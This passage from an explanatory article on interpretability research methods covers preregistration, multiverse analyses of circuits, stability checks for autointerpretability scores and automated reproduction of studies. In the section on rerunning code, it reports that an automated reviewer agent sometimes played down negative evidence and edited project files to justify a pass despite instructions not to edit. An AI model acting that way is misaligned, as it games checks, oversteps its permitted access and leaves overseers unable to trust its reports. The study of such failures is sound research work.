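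If the same explanation applied to Mahale's circuits, the claims would differ even though the mechanism was the same. Mahale rejects this and concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable, because they don't succeed on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on 60.3% of prompts, but their accuracies alone would produce about 59.7% agreement. Correcting for chance with the formula used for multiple-choice tests, (p − c)/(1 − c), gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015.

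That doesn't follow for circuits that perform the task well. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts and fail on unrelated ones agree on 90.5%, but their kappa is 0. Kappa then shows only that their few errors don't coincide, which could result from the disturbance each type of ablation causes. Average accuracy was also as low as 51%. If the test was a choice between two names, those circuits were performing at about chance, and a kappa near 0 is not evidence about their mechanism. Kappa also requires both circuits to be scored on the same prompts. The seed selects the prompts in this study, so if each circuit was scored on its own sample, kappa would be near 0 regardless of their mechanisms.

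The two studies also compare different kinds of circuits. Makou and colleagues kept the search method and ablation fixed, and in models of 160 million parameters or more, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the methods and included circuits that barely work. The search methods may partly explain why those circuits perform poorly. In the larger Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG, which belongs to the family of methods Mahale used, recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy at sizes where ACDC recovered 79–99%. The two conclusions could therefore both be right, if working circuits from one method are interchangeable but circuits from different methods are not.

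To settle this, a researcher could take circuits from many specifications, keep those that recover at least 90% of the model's accuracy, match them for size, and apply the transfer tests of Makou and colleagues. The accuracy test would have to leave intact only the connections each circuit includes. When Makou and colleagues instead left intact all outgoing connections from every included component, measured accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, which would let many failing circuits pass.

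## How can researchers avoid reporting only the favourable comparison?

Researchers who run only one of many defensible specifications often choose it after seeing some results. Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed that undisclosed flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data can greatly increase the rate of false positives, or findings of an effect that doesn't exist. Vaccaro (2026) reviews that literature in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* and explains that flexibility can have this effect even when researchers don't intend to mislead.

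### Selection without dishonesty

Suppose a researcher has a new method for finding neurons and hopes it beats an older one on benchmarks A and B, but the two methods are equally good.

A researcher might test the difference after every 200 questions and stop as soon as it is significant. A single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time, but five tests on a growing sample give at least one about 14% of the time.

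Researchers also look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. Suppose 20 of 100 comparisons each contain a bug, with ten bugs favouring the new method and ten favouring the old one. If researchers check only the disappointing results, they can remove the ten bugs that hurt the new method. Every fix is correct, but all the remaining bugs favour the new method.

If a new method beats the baseline on F1 but not on AUC, researchers can easily find a respectable reason to make F1 the headline metric. They can also use real artifacts to justify ignoring a benchmark. If benchmark B disagrees with benchmark A, they can point out that B has longer answers or rarer concepts, which may well be true. The same objection might apply to A, but they are unlikely to raise it when A gives the expected result.

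Gelman and Loken argued in 2013 that the problem, which they called the garden of forking paths, can arise even if a researcher runs only one analysis. A researcher who notices a large gap in F1 and tests only that gap has run one test, but would have tested AUC instead if the large gap had been there. The false-positive rate depends on all the tests that the data could have led the researcher to choose.

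### Twenty-four chances

A researcher with four metrics, three cut-offs and two benchmarks has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to compare the methods. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%. The chance is 46% if only false positives that favour the new method count.

Real tests aren't independent, because they use the same model and many of the same questions. Some metrics are also nearly redundant. For example, F1 and the Jaccard index always rank two methods the same way on a given benchmark.

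| Relation between the 24 tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| All independent | 71% |
| Equivalent to six independent tests | 26% |
| Identical within each benchmark, independent between benchmarks | 10% |
| All identical | 5% |

The expected number of false positives is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 in every row. Dependence between the tests lowers the chance of getting at least one because the false positives occur together. If all the tests are identical, 5% of studies have 24 false positives and the rest have none. A researcher who ran one of those 5% could truthfully report that the result held for every metric, cut-off and benchmark, so agreement between closely related analyses is weak evidence of robustness.

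### Separating exploration from confirmation

As with selecting neurons, the simplest protection is to confirm the result on new data. If the researcher chooses one comparison and runs it on questions that nobody has scored yet, the chance of a false positive is 5% again, no matter how many analyses came before.

Readers can't tell from a finished paper whether the researcher chose the comparison before or after seeing those questions. Preregistration provides evidence of the order. Before the confirmatory run, the researcher publishes a timestamped record of the hypotheses, the methods and the rule for interpreting the result.

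Vaccaro proposes this for behavioural experiments in which language models play economic games or respond to moral dilemmas. Vaccaro argues that these experiments involve many defensible choices and are very easy to rerun. Human experiments also involve many choices, but the need to recruit participants limits how many a researcher can try. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave fewer choices. Interpretability experiments on small models, like the language-model experiments, involve many choices and are easy to rerun.

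Vaccaro demonstrated the risk by testing whether language models exhibit anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier (the anchor). The 2,430 specifications varied the model family, the system prompt, the question content, the treatment of outliers and two features of the anchor. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong reverse effect, in which estimates moved away from the anchor. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and report consistent evidence across model families, even though most of the other specifications would give a different result.

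The preregistration template in the paper covers the choices that a researcher could otherwise make after seeing the results. Its entries are for behavioural experiments, so the right-hand column adapts them to interpretability.

| Entry in the template | Equivalent for neurons or circuits |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and sampling settings | Model and SAE checkpoints, layers, type of ablation |
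| Full text of every prompt | Original and corrupted prompts, or the rule for drawing them |
| Pilot history, including the prompts and models tried | Metrics, cut-offs, layers and seeds tried |
| Primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule | Primary metric and cut-off, and the difference that would support the claim |
| Treatment of refused or malformed answers | Also the treatment of inactive neurons and crashed runs |
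| All variants in a robustness test | All specifications, and how to summarise them |
| Statement that data collection has not begun | Statement that nobody has scored the confirmation set |

The template also allows plans with several stages, as long as the researcher writes the rules for moving between them in advance. For example, a researcher could plan to replace benchmark B with benchmark C if the model gets less than 60% of B right in a pilot. Departures from the plan are acceptable if the researcher discloses and justifies them.

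Some evidence suggests that preregistration reduces selective reporting. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original psychology studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others. Less selective reporting could explain this, but researchers who preregister may also choose different questions or study smaller effects.

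### What Mahale registered

The multiverse study of circuits described earlier is an unusually complete example of preregistration in interpretability. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the grid, the exclusion criteria and the program that turns circuits into claims, and tagged the plan in a public code repository. The plan included two draft abstracts, one for each direction of the result. Writing both conclusions in advance makes it harder to present an unexpected result as the predicted one. It also shows whether a study can produce an unfavourable conclusion.

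Three outcomes had decision rules.

| Outcome | Rule fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often two specifications lead to different claims | More than 20%, including the lower end of the 95% interval | Met |
| The same rate for random circuits | Not distinguishable from that for discovered circuits | Not met |
| How much more often two circuits lead to different claims than differ in whether they get a prompt right | More than 10 percentage points | Met (33 points) |

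The last result shows that a preregistered figure can still be misleading. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those six. Mahale published the registered figure because the plan required it, and put the breakdown by size next to it.

One search objective crashed in all 220 of its configurations because of an error in the software library. Mahale reported the failure as a finding instead of repairing the error, because the library was part of what the study was testing. Before locking the plan, Mahale also disclosed that a trial of six configurations had shown the threshold would exclude far more circuits under some metrics than others.

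An append-only log records each deviation, its date, and whether the decision came before or after the affected result. When some confidence intervals turned out to be invalid, Mahale published those estimates without intervals instead of devising a new estimator after seeing the results. A script also checks every number in the paper against the stored data, which prevents copying errors in either direction.

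An independent registry such as OSF Registries provides better evidence of when a plan was written than a Git commit does, because the author's own computer sets the commit's date. Even an independent date can't rule out that the researcher had already run the experiment privately. Confirming the result on a model released after the registration would be more convincing.

### A stability check and a checklist

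General templates don't specify which details matter for a particular kind of score. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of texts can substantially change a feature's autointerpretability score, so they propose a four-step stability check and a reporting checklist for these scores.

1. Choose one part of the pipeline to vary. The default is the random draw of texts, because it is the cheapest to repeat and often the least stable.
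2. Score the same features in several independent runs, changing only that part.
3. Compute the ICC, which shows whether features keep their scores. A value below 0.5 means that the scores are unreliable.
4. Compute the top-k lift, which shows whether the same features score highest. A value below 2 means that the selection of features is close to random.

Comparing papers on a metric that fails either threshold requires caution or a standardised pipeline. Van der Ben and colleagues say that passing both thresholds is necessary for a reliable comparison but does not guarantee that the metric measures interpretability.

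The lift threshold is too lenient for small selections. In the earlier example with 200 features, two top-ten lists that share only one feature would barely pass. Reporting the number of shared features alongside the lift would show how small the overlap is. The check also covers only individual features, so comparing two SAEs' average scores requires separate repeated runs.

The checklist has five fields.

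| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject area |
| Sampling | Number of activating texts and how they were selected, such as ten from the top 100 |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model that writes the descriptions |
| Stability | ICC, top-k lift or both |

The five fields leave out the model that scores the descriptions. The study kept this model fixed, and its limitations section lists it as another possible source of instability. Papers should also report the scorer, its prompt and the number of texts used for scoring, since two papers could match on all five fields and still differ in these details.

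### Rerunning the code

Checklists and registrations rely on researchers to describe their own work accurately. An independent check can compare the description with what the code does. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an automated system for this called MechEvalAgent. It runs on Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, and has three parts:

- The coherence check compares the plan, code, results and conclusions with one another. It also looks for uncertainty estimates and for reasons behind the main choices.
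- The reproducibility check runs the code. An agent that can't see the original report then repeats the experiment from the plan and code, and another agent compares the results.
- The generalisability check tries the finding on another model, on new data and, where possible, on a related task.

Bai and colleagues applied the system to 30 interpretability projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten addressing open questions. The other ten were code repositories for human-written research. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. Individual execution checks failed 60% of the time, and consistency checks failed 27.3%.

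One agent-written project computed its main correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so. This didn't favour the finding, since the reported value was 0.66 and the full dataset gave 0.72. Another agent-written project's report said that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for indirect object identification, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. One human-written project's repository lacked the code for two published experiments.

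The headline rates don't describe published papers, because two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents and the paper pools them with the rest. The system also raises the failure rate by running every evaluation three times and passing an item only if all three runs pass it. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, 71% of sound projects would fail at least one of the eight items, because each project has 24 chances of a wrong failure. Some items also have little to do with reproducibility, such as whether one block of code repeats another.

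Many of the failures were probably real, however. Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures, and the system found 67 of these and 51 others. Its overall agreement with the experts was above 80%, but versions that couldn't run code averaged only about 45%. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, while the system took under half an hour on agent-written projects and about an hour on human-written ones. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project, so the study doesn't show how often two humans would agree.

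Automated reviewers can also be biased towards favourable results. In early runs, Bai and colleagues' system sometimes played down negative evidence or edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to edit. The team then restricted its access to the files and tracked changes. Rerunning published code also can't reveal experiments that the researchers left out of the repository. As Vaccaro points out, open-source code lets others repeat the published analysis but doesn't show how many alternatives the researchers tried first.

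### Agreement with published findings

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automated researcher could rediscover published results. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits from six published analyses and asked it to work out what each component does by running experiments. A second language model, GPT-5, then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but the paper gives three reasons to distrust the score.

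The published explanation may be incomplete. An earlier study called one attention head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 general texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head may still act as a previous-token head on the original task, but an agent that correctly described its broader behaviour would lose marks.

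The score also doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass, scored about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments. Testing a hypothesis on new prompts does not in itself raise the score, although it is the step most likely to expose an unfounded claim.

The model may also already know the answer. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the published heads of the indirect object identification circuit and their functions. This problem was easy to miss because Claude didn't mention recognising the task during the evaluation and its answers were imperfect. To measure how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled versions. Accuracy fell sharply when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory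 can't explain all of the agent's performance. Accuracy changed little at lower levels, possibly because the agent used its memory or because it could still see the pattern despite the scrambling.

Scoring a reviewer on agreement with the literature rewards it for confirming published findings, even selectively reported ones. The proposed alternative doesn't need published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of swapping every pair of heads in five circuits and checked whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, groups from the published analyses scored 0.02 to 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28 to −0.18. This tests only whether the groups are coherent, so a system could score well and still describe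 the heads' function wrongly.

### Continuous review

Some conflicts become clear only when later researchers compare several studies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024), that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Wu et al. (2025) found that both explanations were partly right, but that they could not be compared directly because the papers' experimental methods differed.

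Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where such comparisons could happen sooner. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts, partial results and criticisms that don't amount to a paper, and others could comment or continue the work at any time. Profiles would credit them for reviews and small corrections. The community would turn recurring lessons into revisable guidelines. One guideline suggested so far is to guard against cherry-picking by testing on random or complete samples and reporting negative cases.

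The proposal also includes a system that links each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If a later experiment refuted an assumption, the system would lower the rating of every claim that relied on that assumption and alert the people following those claims. Automated agents could help trace the links, with humans checking the results.

The platform would give researchers somewhere to post unfavourable results, which preregistration alone does not. But they would still choose what to post, and may find it especially awkward to contradict a colleague's paper under their own name. The proposed anonymous reviewing may help. Lan and colleagues haven't yet tested the platform or recruited users, so its effect is unknown. Their example also shows that ordinary papers can eventually resolve a conflict, so the platform would mainly help by resolving conflicts faster and recording smaller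 ones that nobody writes a paper about.

### Objections to preregistration and full grids

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and researchers often don't know what a neuron might do until they look at it. Requiring a hypothesis first could discourage unexpected discoveries. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore under preregistration if they label the work as exploratory. They can publish a surprising observation with that label and register a follow-up to test it. This is often practical in interpretability because new prompts and random seeds are easy to generate. It is harder when a finding concerns a single expensive model or a small benchmark with no unused questions.

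Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that low costs make selective reporting easier. A rerun can show that one published specification works, but a reader would have to try many others to find out how unusual its result is. A dishonest researcher can still register a plan after finding a specification that works. Asking for the pilot history doesn't prevent this, but the researcher would then have to lie about earlier runs instead of just leaving them out.

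Another objection is that any single registered specification is arbitrary. Researchers can answer it by registering a whole grid and a rule for summarising it, but full grids take a lot of compute. Mahale ran 15,840 specifications on GPT-2 Small, and running that many on a large model would be impractical. Mahale replies that measuring disagreement takes little compute compared with searching for circuits. That is true once someone has run the grid, but a researcher who needs only one circuit would otherwise run only one search.

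Researchers can often reduce the computation by applying different metrics and classification thresholds to the same stored outputs, so the 24 comparisons above might need only one run of each method on each benchmark. For choices that require new runs, they can test a random sample of specifications instead of the full grid, as with specification curves. A sample of 100 estimates the share of specifications that support a claim with a standard error of at most five percentage points. Researchers should register the rule for drawing the sample, because otherwise the choice of specifications becomes another degree of freedom.

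### A one-page report

The template below, filled in with invented entries, is for a claim that some neurons matter more on one benchmark than on another. The researcher completes and registers the first table before scoring the confirmation questions.

| Before the run | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ablating the neurons does more damage on A than on B |
| Model and units | Exact checkpoint; 50 neurons, listed by layer and number |
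| Benchmarks | A: 1,000 trivia questions; B: 1,000 medical questions; all unused, with free-text answers |
| Exploration so far | 14 pilot runs on 600 other questions, with four metrics and three cut-offs |
| Primary metric | Fall in average log-probability per answer token, minus the fall for random neurons |
| Baseline | 99 random sets of 50 neurons, matched by layer and activity |
| Decision rule | "More on A" if the 95% interval for A minus B is above 0; "more on B" if it is below 0; otherwise "no difference shown" |
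| Exclusions | Questions with a wrong answer key; refusals stay in |
| Other analyses | Three more metrics, and cut-offs of 20 and 100 neurons |

The second table reports what happened. In this example, accuracy would have supplied a significant headline, but the registered metric did not.

| After the run | Example |
|---|---|
| Primary result | A: 0.17 (standard error 0.03); B: 0.12 (0.03); A minus B: 0.05, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.13 |
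| All other results | 2 of the 11 other differences significant, both for accuracy; with 50 neurons, accuracy fell by 4 points on A and 1 on B (p = 0.03) |
| Stability | More damage on A in 7 of 10 repeats with newly selected neurons |
| Failed or discarded runs | One crash, repeated with the same settings; nothing discarded |
| Deviations | None |
| Excluded questions | 9 from A and 12 from B, after the same check of both answer keys and before scoring |
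| Remaining differences | Answers on B are twice as long, and the subject also differs |
| Conclusion | No difference shown; the accuracy result is exploratory and needs new questions |
| Materials | Links to the registration, code, score for each question and full table of results |
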